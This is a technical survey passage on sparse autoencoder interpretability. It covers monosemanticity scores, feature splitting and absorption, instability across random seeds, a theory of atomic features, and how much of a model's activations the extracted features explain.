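Several groups have tried to reduce single meaning to a number that needs no written description. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, find no consensus on how to define such a number. They compare three earlier scores with their own:

| Score | Calculation | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
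| Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) | Change in how well a classifier recognises a concept when latents are removed or added | Someone has labelled the relevant concepts |
| Jensen-Shannon score | ½KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½KL(*Q*‖*M*), where *P* and *Q* are the latent's activations on two concepts and *M* is their average | The labels include everything the latent might respond to |
| MonoSemanticity score (MS) | Σ*w* cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ) / Σ*w* over pairs of inputs, where *e* is an input's vector in another network and *w* is the pair's weight | The other network considers the same things similar as people do |
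| Tversky score | Latents active on both inputs ÷ latents active on either, averaged over pairs of inputs that activate the latent | Inputs that share a concept also share their context |

In the Jensen-Shannon formula, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another. The score ranges from 0 bits for no separation to 1 bit for perfect separation. A latent that is active on 90% of contracts and 10% of recipes scores 0.53 bits. If the latent also fires on Korean text, the score does not change unless Korean text is one of the labelled concepts.

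The MS score needs no labels, but it depends on the network that supplies the vectors. Filus and Pokuciński found that the average similarity between images was 0.07 in DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP, and MS scores rose in the same order. CLIP places all images in a relatively narrow range of directions, so much of a high MS score from CLIP may reflect this geometry rather than the latent's meaning.

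The Tversky score uses only the SAE's own latents. Take three photographs that activate a latent for wings:

- a gull, with active latents for wings, beaks, feathers and sky
- a robin, with wings, beaks, feathers and branches
- an aeroplane, with wings, engines and sky

The gull and the robin share three latents out of five, or 0.6. The gull and the aeroplane share two out of five, or 0.4, and the robin and the aeroplane share one out of six, or 0.17. The average is 0.39, and without the aeroplane it would be 0.6. But "wings" is a single concept, even though it occurs in different surroundings. The score therefore penalises general concepts, and it could reward a latent that mixes two things that always appear together. Filus and Pokuciński recommend also checking how much the activating inputs vary, and expect the score to work best on natural images, where related things tend to appear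 together.

They tested the Tversky score on SAEs for the three image networks. With DINOv3, its correlation with MS was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 settings, but with CLIP the correlation fell as low as 0.22. One DINOv3 latent responded to animals, textures, boats and food. Its Tversky score was only 0.05, but MS ranked it above a somewhat less mixed latent.

The better evidence comes from a deletion experiment. The researchers trained a classifier on each SAE's latents, then switched off the latents most relevant to a given class of image. Accuracy on that class fell further for SAEs with higher average Tversky scores. When they removed only one latent, the correlation between the score and the drop in accuracy was 0.84 for DINOv3, 0.78 for CLIP and 0.72 for BLIP2. MS predicted the drop better than the Tversky score on DINOv3 and BLIP2, but worse on CLIP. Both scores therefore give some indication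 of whether a class depends on a few latents. The experiment doesn't validate the scores of individual latents, and it didn't involve a language model.

Language allows a check that images don't, because the same word can have several senses. In this invented case, two latents both fire on "bank" in a sentence about money:

| | "She deposited it at the bank" | "They sat on the river bank" | "He repaid the lender" |
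|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | fires on "bank" | fires on "bank" | silent |
| Latent B | fires on "bank" | silent | fires on "lender" |

Latent A stands for a word and latent B for a concept, so an auditor looking for fraud would need B. A judge could describe either in a few words and get a high detection score for both, because they differ only on the sentences about the river and the lender. Many latents in random networks merely identify a token, and these would behave like A. Whether A counts as monosemantic is the same problem as with the John neuron, but on the input side.

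## Whether there is one correct set of features

Suppose two teams each train an SAE on the same layer of the same model. Both SAEs reconstruct the activations equally well with equally few active latents, but one has a latent for Albert Einstein where the other has latents for scientists, Germany and famous people. Does either SAE find the features the model actually uses? The answer matters to an auditor, who might find a hidden objective with one SAE and miss it with the other.

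Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. Bricken and colleagues (2023) conjectured that an ideal set of features exists and that dictionary learning would find it if the dictionary size were unlimited. If they are right, a smaller dictionary should differ from a larger one only in making coarser distinctions.

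### Splitting

A larger dictionary sometimes divides one feature into several more specific ones. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64 text. With 4,096 latents there were three, and with 16,384 there were many more. One of the three fires more on letters, another fires more on digits, and the third fires on base64 that encodes readable text. Distinguishing letters from digits helps the model predict the next token, because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into a single token, so the token after a digit is almost never another digit. The researchers call this division feature splitting. They also noticed that latents from a small dictionary can merge in a larger one as well as split, so the pattern is more complicated than a branching tree.

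Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones to test how their dictionaries are related. If an added latent reduces the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it increases the error, the smaller SAE already captured that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

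Both kinds were common. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure". Where it is active, the smaller SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. Small dictionaries therefore omit some features entirely, so they are not complete summaries. This does not count against the conjecture that an ideal set of features exists.

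### Latents with parts

Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one, as if they were combinations of them. To look for the components, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the first's 49,152 output directions, one per latent. The second SAE reconstructed each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents", using four on average. The latent for Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

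Given descriptions of the meta-latents that make up a latent, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

But the meta-latents explain only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they miss much of what distinguishes one latent from another. Bricken and colleagues suggest another reason for the overlap, which is that features have similar directions when they should have similar effects on the model's output. A model could have a genuine feature for Einstein and place it near its features for physics and Germany because all three make some of the same words more likely. The experiment shows that the direction can be divided, but it doesn't establish whether the model treats Einstein as one thing or several.

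### Why the penalty favours compounds

Many such latents may be products of SAE training, since an SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by giving a frequent combination its own latent.

Two of the three directions from the earlier triangle, A = (1, 0) and B = (−0.5, 0.87), are 120 degrees apart. When both features are present with strength 1, the activation vector is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. An SAE with separate latents for A and B needs two activations of 1, for a total of 2, while an SAE with a latent for the compound, pointing along (0.5, 0.87), needs only one activation of 1. Both reconstruct the vector exactly, but the compound latent halves the penalty.

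The saving depends on the angle θ between the directions, because the sum has length √(2 + 2 cos θ):

| Angle between the two directions | Penalty with separate latents | Penalty with one compound latent |
|---|---|---|
| 120° | 2 | 1 |
| 90° | 2 | 1.41 |
| 60° | 2 | 1.73 |

A compound latent incurs a smaller penalty than two separate latents whenever the angle between their directions is above zero. A TopK SAE has no penalty but limits how many latents can be active, so using the compound leaves room for one more.

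A compound takes up an extra latent, so it helps the SAE only if the dictionary has room. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. Six latents can describe three colours and three shapes, with two active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one is active. Colour and shape are independent here and the six latents are the right answer, yet the SAE scores better on its training objective with nine. This raises a difficulty for the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues, because a dictionary of unlimited size would have unlimited room for compounds.

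### Absorption

The penalty causes a worse problem when one feature implies another, as being the word "short" implies beginning with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and found a latent that seems to detect words beginning with S. It fires on most of them but not on "short". Another latent, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, fires there instead.

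The model still has the information that "short" begins with S, because the latent for "short" carries it. This latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for initial S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Ablating it had no significant effect after the researchers removed the part of its direction that matches the probe.

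Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and prove that it lowers the SAE's loss. Let *s* be the direction for "begins with S" and *t* the direction for "short", at right angles to each other. The SAE can give the "short" latent the combined direction *s* + *t*, and subtract the reading along *t* from the S latent's input:

| Word | Separate latents: "S", "short" | Total | After absorption: "S", "short" | Total |
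|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| short | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1 | 1 |

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases. (The proof lets the combined direction be longer than 1. If the length is fixed, as in many SAEs, the total for "short" still falls, but to 1.41 instead of 1.) Absorption needs no extra latent this time, so even a small dictionary can gain from it.

The researchers confirmed this with four invented features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed it, even though it had a latent for every feature. So two dictionaries can fit the same data perfectly, and training can produce the one that doesn't match the features used to generate the data. A lower loss is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary is closer to the model's own features.

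Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds from Google's first Gemma Scope collection, and was more frequent in wider and sparser SAEs. This could mislead an auditor. A latent labelled "deception" might fire on most examples of lying but not on forged invoices, because forged invoices have their own latent. The auditor can't find this gap with the usual check, which is to read the texts on which the latent fires.

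### Different seeds, different latents

Compounds and absorption follow from the loss, so every training run might produce the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether different runs learn the same features. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights.

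An algorithm paired up the latents of two dictionaries so that their average similarity was as high as possible, once using the directions the latents read and once using those they write. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On Pythia-160M, 42% of the latents in a dictionary of 32,768 were shared between two dictionaries trained with different seeds. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, only 30% were. Even among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of a typical dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, likewise reports that often fewer than 50% of latents stay the same across seeds.

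Many of the unshared latents were hard to interpret, but others had clear descriptions. One, with a detection score of 0.87, fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The SAE trained from the other seed had no similar latent. An auditor who trained only one SAE would have had at least a 50% chance of missing any given latent like this.

Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs with the older penalty on total activation agreed much more than TopK SAEs did. These results help explain why Bricken and colleagues, who used the older penalty and a small dictionary, found good agreement in 2023, even between two separately trained language models. The typical latent's activity had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

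Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features a model truly uses. Their evidence also fits a less sceptical reading. If the model has millions of features and each SAE has room for only 32,768, two SAEs could differ because each learned a different part of the same list. We would then expect them to share the most common features, and the latents that fired most often did tend to appear in all nine dictionaries.

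### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, turned this reading into a mathematical theory in October 2026. They start from a postulate about the vector *f*(*x*) that a model produces for a text *x*:

*f*(*x*) = *Az*(*x*)

The columns of *A* are *M* directions of length 1, which they call atoms. The list *z*(*x*) gives the strength of each atom in the text. No strength is negative, and at most *K* of them are above zero. The directions must also stay clearly distinguishable when several are combined:

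‖*Av*‖ ≥ *γ*‖*v*‖

for every list *v* with at most 2*K* nonzero entries, where *γ* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. This prevents small groups of directions from cancelling out. The triangle satisfies the condition if only one feature occurs at a time, but not if two can occur together, because A, B and C add up to zero.

Now suppose that someone proposes a rival dictionary that describes every text exactly, *f*(*x*) = *Bu*(*x*), with *m* directions of which at most *k* are active. It must satisfy the same condition on its directions. Peng and colleagues prove that the rival is identical to the atoms, apart from the order of the list, if any of the following holds:

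- *m* = *M* and *k* = *K*
- *k* < *K*
- *m* < *M* and *k* < 2*K*

By this theorem, no other dictionary can describe the model exactly with fewer active features, and one with fewer directions must sometimes have at least twice as many features active at once. The theorem does not rule out other dictionaries that have more directions and are no sparser.

The nine latents for coloured shapes seem to contradict this, because they use one active latent where the true features use two. But the theorem doesn't apply to that example, because it assumes that the strengths in every combination of *K* features vary freely, whereas blue and square are either present or absent. If a text could be strongly about blueness and slightly about squareness, or the reverse, no single "blue square" direction would fit both. The case for unique atoms therefore depends on features varying in strength, which is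 plausible for a topic but less so for beginning with the letter S.

Researchers don't know whether real dictionaries meet the condition on directions either. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this poorly understood, and adds that an SAE's simple encoder may be too weak to find the sparsest description even when the dictionary is correct. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that if the triangle's three features have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, an SAE with exactly the right directions reads them as 0.3, 0 and 0. They prove that an SAE recovers the true features, and that the solution is unique, in the limit where features are so rare that they almost never occur together. Their analysis leaves out the sparsity penalty.

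### Recovering atoms with a dictionary that is too small

Unlimited dictionaries don't exist, so the uniqueness theorem alone predicts little about real SAEs. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the recovery principle. It says that a dictionary with fewer latents than there are atoms still finds the most common atoms, provided its sparsity is right and its loss is close to the best possible. Number the atoms from the most to the least common, and let *p*ᵢ be the share of texts in which atom *i* is present. A dictionary of size *m* is guaranteed to recover the atom if

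*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* × (*p*ₘ₊₁ + *p*ₘ₊₂ + … + *p*_M)

where *C* is a constant. The atom must be common compared with everything that the dictionary has no room for. A larger dictionary leaves less out, so the list of recovered atoms grows from the top.

The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary size, so guaranteeing four times as many takes 16 times as many latents. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the guarantee covers.

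The theory also offers an explanation of splitting. Suppose there are atoms for pets, dogs and cats, and the pet atom is present whenever either of the others is. An SAE with one latent for these atoms learns a blend that fires on all pets. An SAE with two does best with "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn pets, dogs and cats separately. Peng and colleagues call the blends molecules, and predict that the general latents that disappear as dictionaries grow will return in even larger dictionaries.

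This conflicts with the result that absorption occurs even when every feature could have its own latent. The theory avoids the conflict through another assumption about strengths. Absorption requires the general latent to subtract the specific feature's strength from the general feature's. If "pet" has strength 0.4 and "dog" 0.9, the result is −0.5, which an SAE can't represent. Peng and colleagues assume that the specific feature can be stronger than the general one, whereas Chanin and colleagues assume in their proof that it never is. Neither assumption has been shown to hold in real models.

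### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on vectors for 90 million texts. The vectors came from two embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and the other Nemotron, which is based on Llama. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, mainly for finding texts with similar meanings.

The theory predicts that common atoms stay in the dictionary as it grows. In the dictionaries of size 4,096, 73% of the latents for Gemini and 69% of those for Nemotron had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. When the researchers compared the latents' activity instead of their directions, the figures were 60% and 66%.

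SAEs trained on different data sets should also share the atoms that are common in both sets. When SAEs trained on five data sets were compared in pairs, 26–59% of latents matched. At most 15% of PCA directions matched, and typically about 1%, so similarity between the data sets doesn't explain the result by itself.

The last prediction was that general latents return at large sizes. In tests on word beginnings, cities and biological species, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents were best on average at every level, from the general categories to the specific ones. Words beginning with "a" show the predicted dip most clearly. These are the shares of such words that the best latent for "a" detected in the Gemini SAEs:

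| Dictionary size | Words in "ah-" | Words in "ab-" | Words in "ap-" | Words in "as-" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

This is good evidence against the idea that larger dictionaries only divide features more finely. But the dip depended on the sparsity setting. The researchers had allowed 32 active latents in the smallest SAEs and 128 in the largest, and when they allowed 128 in the smaller SAEs too, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. If so, a researcher can avoid it by choosing the right number, but that number depends on *K*, which nobody knows for a real model. They also infer that the penalty in the large dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet was too strong.

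The tests leave out the residual stream, which holds the activations auditors most want to read and which Peng and colleagues name as a natural next step. A vector that summarises a text for a search engine may be organised differently from one that a model uses halfway through predicting a word. Peng and colleagues also treat the latents of their largest SAE as atoms when they break down the latents of smaller SAEs, so they would miss any compounds in the largest one. If all models shared one set of atoms, as they speculate, the two largest dictionaries should overlap heavily, but only about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in the Gemini dictionary (8%) had a close match in Nemotron's.

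### The latents that don't come back

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied how much SAE latents depend on the random seed. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream at one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

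Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents fire less often. The unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial things. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had good descriptions. Agreement between seeds is therefore better evidence than a high description score that a latent reflects something the model learned.

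So far this supports the atomic theory, because every run finds the same core of features. The unstable latents are harder to reconcile with it. They differ from run to run, but together they occupy nearly the same part of the activation space each time. Similarly, two people could describe positions on the same map using different pairs of axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and south-east. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 invented features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Their SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

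It may be a mistake to ask which dictionary is right for that part of the space, and researchers would do better to describe the plane. Circular or curved features would produce the same pattern. The atomic theory is also consistent with this, because 20 directions in a plane violate its condition on cancelling, so its guarantee of unique atoms doesn't apply there.

Findings on sparsity also appear to conflict. Peng and colleagues attribute splitting to too few active latents, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that allowing more made the GPT-2 dictionaries less reproducible. As they raised the number from 32 to 80, the unstable share grew from 5% to 12% and the stable share fell from 62% to 50%. Paulo and Belrose had found the same trend. Peng and colleagues' explanation and these results could both be right if 32 is already near or above the right number for that layer of GPT-2, but no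 one has an independent way to check.

### More data and better training

More data reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it. In the GPT-2 experiment, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, even though the reconstruction was already nearly as good. They also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge as the data grow, but the proof assumes that the SAE's loss has a single best set of features. If several sets are equally good, more data can't determine which one is correct.

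Changes to training can make separate runs produce more similar features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, built a new dictionary from the ones that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. It had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary dictionary and reconstructed the activations almost as well. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) improves agreement without pooling runs. In an ordinary SAE, the direction a latent reads and the direction it writes can diverge. The paper's method forces the dot product of the two to equal 1 for every latent, which reduces the number of different solutions training can reach.

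Some reported agreement between SAEs comes from starting their training runs the same way. Brzozowski and Chung find that another method, the archetypal SAE, appeared stable because its runs began from the same starting points. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope collection used the same random seed, so similarities between those dictionaries may come partly from the shared seed.

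Even real agreement between seeds doesn't make a dictionary correct. In the example of "short", the product of the read and write directions is 1 for both latents, before and after absorption, so the constraint that Brzozowski and Chung impose allows either solution. The older sparsity penalty gives the most reproducible dictionaries in the GPT-2 experiment, with under 1% of latents unstable, yet Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss under that same penalty. Comparing seeds can expose a latent that one run produced by chance, but not a mistake that lowers the loss in every run.

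## How much of the model the extracted features explain

A dictionary could miss most of what the model computes even if every latent in it had a clear meaning. Researchers measure how much it covers by comparing the rebuilt activation vectors with the originals, comparing the model's predictions with and without the rebuilt vectors, or tracing how much of a particular output the latents account for.

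### Variance explained

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of variance explained:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²)

Here *x* is an activation vector, *x̂* is its reconstruction and *x̄* is the average vector. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet. Each explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average.

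The share of variance explained gives very little weight to rare features. Suppose features lie at right angles and have strength 1 whenever they are present. A feature present on a share *p* of tokens adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance. If it is present on one token in ten, it adds 0.09, as much as 9,000 features that are each present on one token in 100,000. An SAE can therefore omit thousands of rare features with little loss in variance explained.

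In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 3,200 invented features packed into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

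SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B still explained 79% of the variance when each latent's output direction was forced to stay close to a random starting direction, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so training could still improve the directions somewhat. This weakens the test, but the result still shows that a dictionary can explain most of the variance without having found the right directions.

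### The rise in the model's loss

A more practical test is to run the language model on the rebuilt vectors and see how much worse it predicts text. Researchers often report the result as "loss recovered", which compares the increase in loss with the increase from setting the activations to zero. Suppose the model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the rebuilt vectors and 12 with zeros. The SAE has recovered (12 − 2.2) / (12 − 2.0) = 98% of the loss. But zeros make the model's predictions so bad that even a poor SAE gets a high score.

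On this scale, the dictionary of 16 million latents that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2%. They considered the number misleading and instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE inserted. It would take 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. This does not mean that the dictionary contains only a tenth of what GPT-4 learned, because loss falls so slowly as compute grows that even a small rise in loss corresponds to a large reduction in compute.

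An SAE can also score well by using many latents at once. Ghosh and colleagues report 99.7% of the loss recovered for an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, but about 1,900 of its latents were active on an average token. The model's residual stream has only 2,304 dimensions. Reconstructing a vector from almost as many latents as it has dimensions is easy, and 1,900 labels per token are too many for a person to read.

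Like explained variance, the loss is an average. If a reconstruction raises the loss by 5 on one token in 10,000, the average rises by only 0.0005, even if that token is the one that matters to an auditor.

### Dead latents and rare concepts

The size of a dictionary can also exaggerate its coverage, since some latents never fire. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it was inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens:

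| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 12 times as many live ones. Amodei's figure of over 30 million features for this model seems to include the dead latents. If the model has a billion concepts, the live latents would cover about 1% of them, rather than the 3% his figure implies.

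Better training can prevent most dead latents, the ones that never activate. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no precautions, but only 7% were dead in their GPT-4 dictionary. They started each latent's encoder and decoder with the same direction, and trained dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed.

Live latents are more likely to represent common concepts than rare ones. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. Chemical elements that people often write about almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. The two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes, but the smallest had nothing similar.

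To measure how a concept's frequency relates to whether it has its own latent, the researchers took 100–200 single-word concepts from each of four categories (elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). They gave the model a short prompt about each concept, had Claude describe the five most active latents, and asked a person whether any description specifically indicated the concept. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens.

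By this rule, capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens takes a dictionary with about a billion live latents, about 80 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If the necessary training data grow in proportion, as Templeton and colleagues suggest, compute grows with the square of the number of latents, so training this dictionary would take more than 6,000 times as much. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding them all with existing methods would take much more compute than training the model had. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimates that a full map of a frontier model may require billions or trillions of features.

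A concept without its own latent may still be represented by a combination of others. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City. It is also unclear whether a concept's chance of getting a latent depends on its frequency in the model's training data or in the SAE's, because the two frequencies were very similar. If it depends on the SAE's data, researchers could find a rare concept more easily by adding text about it to that data, but they would have to know which concept to look for.

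### What the dictionary leaves out

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the unexplained remainder in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and concluded that it may not consist only of rare features. Larger dictionaries would gradually capture rare features, but they might not eliminate the rest.

They tried to predict an SAE's error from the original activation vector with a linear formula. Such a formula works perfectly if the SAE ignores one direction completely. In the invented layer of three neurons, an SAE with latents for law and recipes but none for the third neuron would turn (3, 4, 2) into (3, 4, 0). The error is then always the third number of the original vector.

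On the real models, the formula predicted about half of the error vector, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. A similar formula usually predicted over 90% of the variation in the error's size. Larger SAEs had large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

As dictionaries grew, the linearly predictable part of the SAE's reconstruction error shrank, so it probably contains features that the SAE has not yet learned. In the middle layers, the remaining error stayed roughly constant as long as the number of active latents did. SAEs trained on the remaining error reconstructed it less well and found less interpretable latents than SAEs trained on the predictable part, which suggests that it contains fewer undiscovered features. The remaining error still raised the model's loss in proportion to its size.

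If the trend continues, no dictionary of this kind will explain everything, however large. Gao and colleagues also found that their results fitted best with a minimum error that more latents would not remove, and suggested that activations may contain denser structure or noise. But the limit may come from the method. When Engels and colleagues used a better search to choose the active latents, this error shrank only slightly, but it shrank more when they added information from SAEs on earlier parts of the model.

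### Error nodes in traced circuits

The measures so far are averages over many texts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to measure how much of a single output the latents explain. It uses cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLP neurons with these latents gives a replacement model.

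In one test, a transcoder with 10 million latents replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer research model. The test used only words that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, and the replacement model chose the same word half the time. Errors in one layer affect the next, so the replacement model can go wrong even if each layer is fairly accurate.

To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add back the difference between each real MLP output and its reconstruction. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model, but only on that prompt, because the corrections are specific to the input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. The resulting graph traces influence from the prompt's tokens through the active latents to the output. Each correction appears as an error node, which affects later nodes but has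 no label and no inputs.

Suppose that 80% of the influence on an output comes from one latent and 20% from an error node. The latent in turn gets 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from another error node. There are two ways to score this graph:

- The replacement score counts only paths that run from the prompt to the output without an error node: 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60.
- The completeness score averages the explained share of each node's inputs, weighted by the node's influence on the output: (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.78.

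In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80. With separate transcoders for each layer, the replacement score fell to 0.37, but the completeness score was still 0.78.

Coverage can be far worse on unusual prompts. When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. (Circuits traced through neurons, as in *ADAG* (2026), need no error nodes because the original neurons stay in place.)

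Other gaps don't show up as error nodes. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given and does not explain them, so a graph can have a high score and still omit the most important step. For example, when asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, Claude correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the prompt, but not to anything that distinguished 1945 from the other years.

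*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to many behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers estimate that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

### Recent figures

Coverage figures from 2025 and 2026 are often higher than those for Claude 3 Sonnet, but they come from smaller models and use different measures:

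| Model | Units | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025) | 30 million transcoder latents, 235 active per token | reconstruction error of 21.7% |
| 18-layer research model (2025) | 10 million transcoder latents, 88 active per token | reconstruction error of 11.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B (Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) | 73,728 SAE latents | 85% of variance explained |
| Gemma 2 2B (Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) | SAE with about 1,900 latents active per token | 99.7% of loss recovered |

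These percentages measure how well the latents reproduce activations or predictions, not how much of the model researchers understand. A latent counts toward them even if nobody has labelled it correctly. Even in simple addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first misread a latent for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 as a latent for sums ending in 5.

### What a latent does in the model

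A label that correctly describes what activates a latent may also leave out what the model uses the latent for. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", which it should complete with "sad". Apart from latents that fire at the start of any text, the three most active ones responded to a wish to be alone, to "be" in phrases such as "want to be", and to the word "alone". But the two with the most effect on the answer were the latent for wanting to be alone and one for sadness, which an auditor who looked only at the most active latents would have missed.

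In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) tried to determine each latent's function from the weights alone. They multiplied the direction a latent writes by the model's output matrix to find which tokens the latent makes more likely. A latent passed their test if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. For example, one latent that passed promotes "cold", "chilled" and "frozen".

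In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the latents passed the test. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost none in the early layers to over half in the last. The exact shares depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, but the pattern across layers barely changed when they moved the cut-offs. Ablation supported the test. Removing a latent that passed typically changed the score of its top token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar latents that failed.

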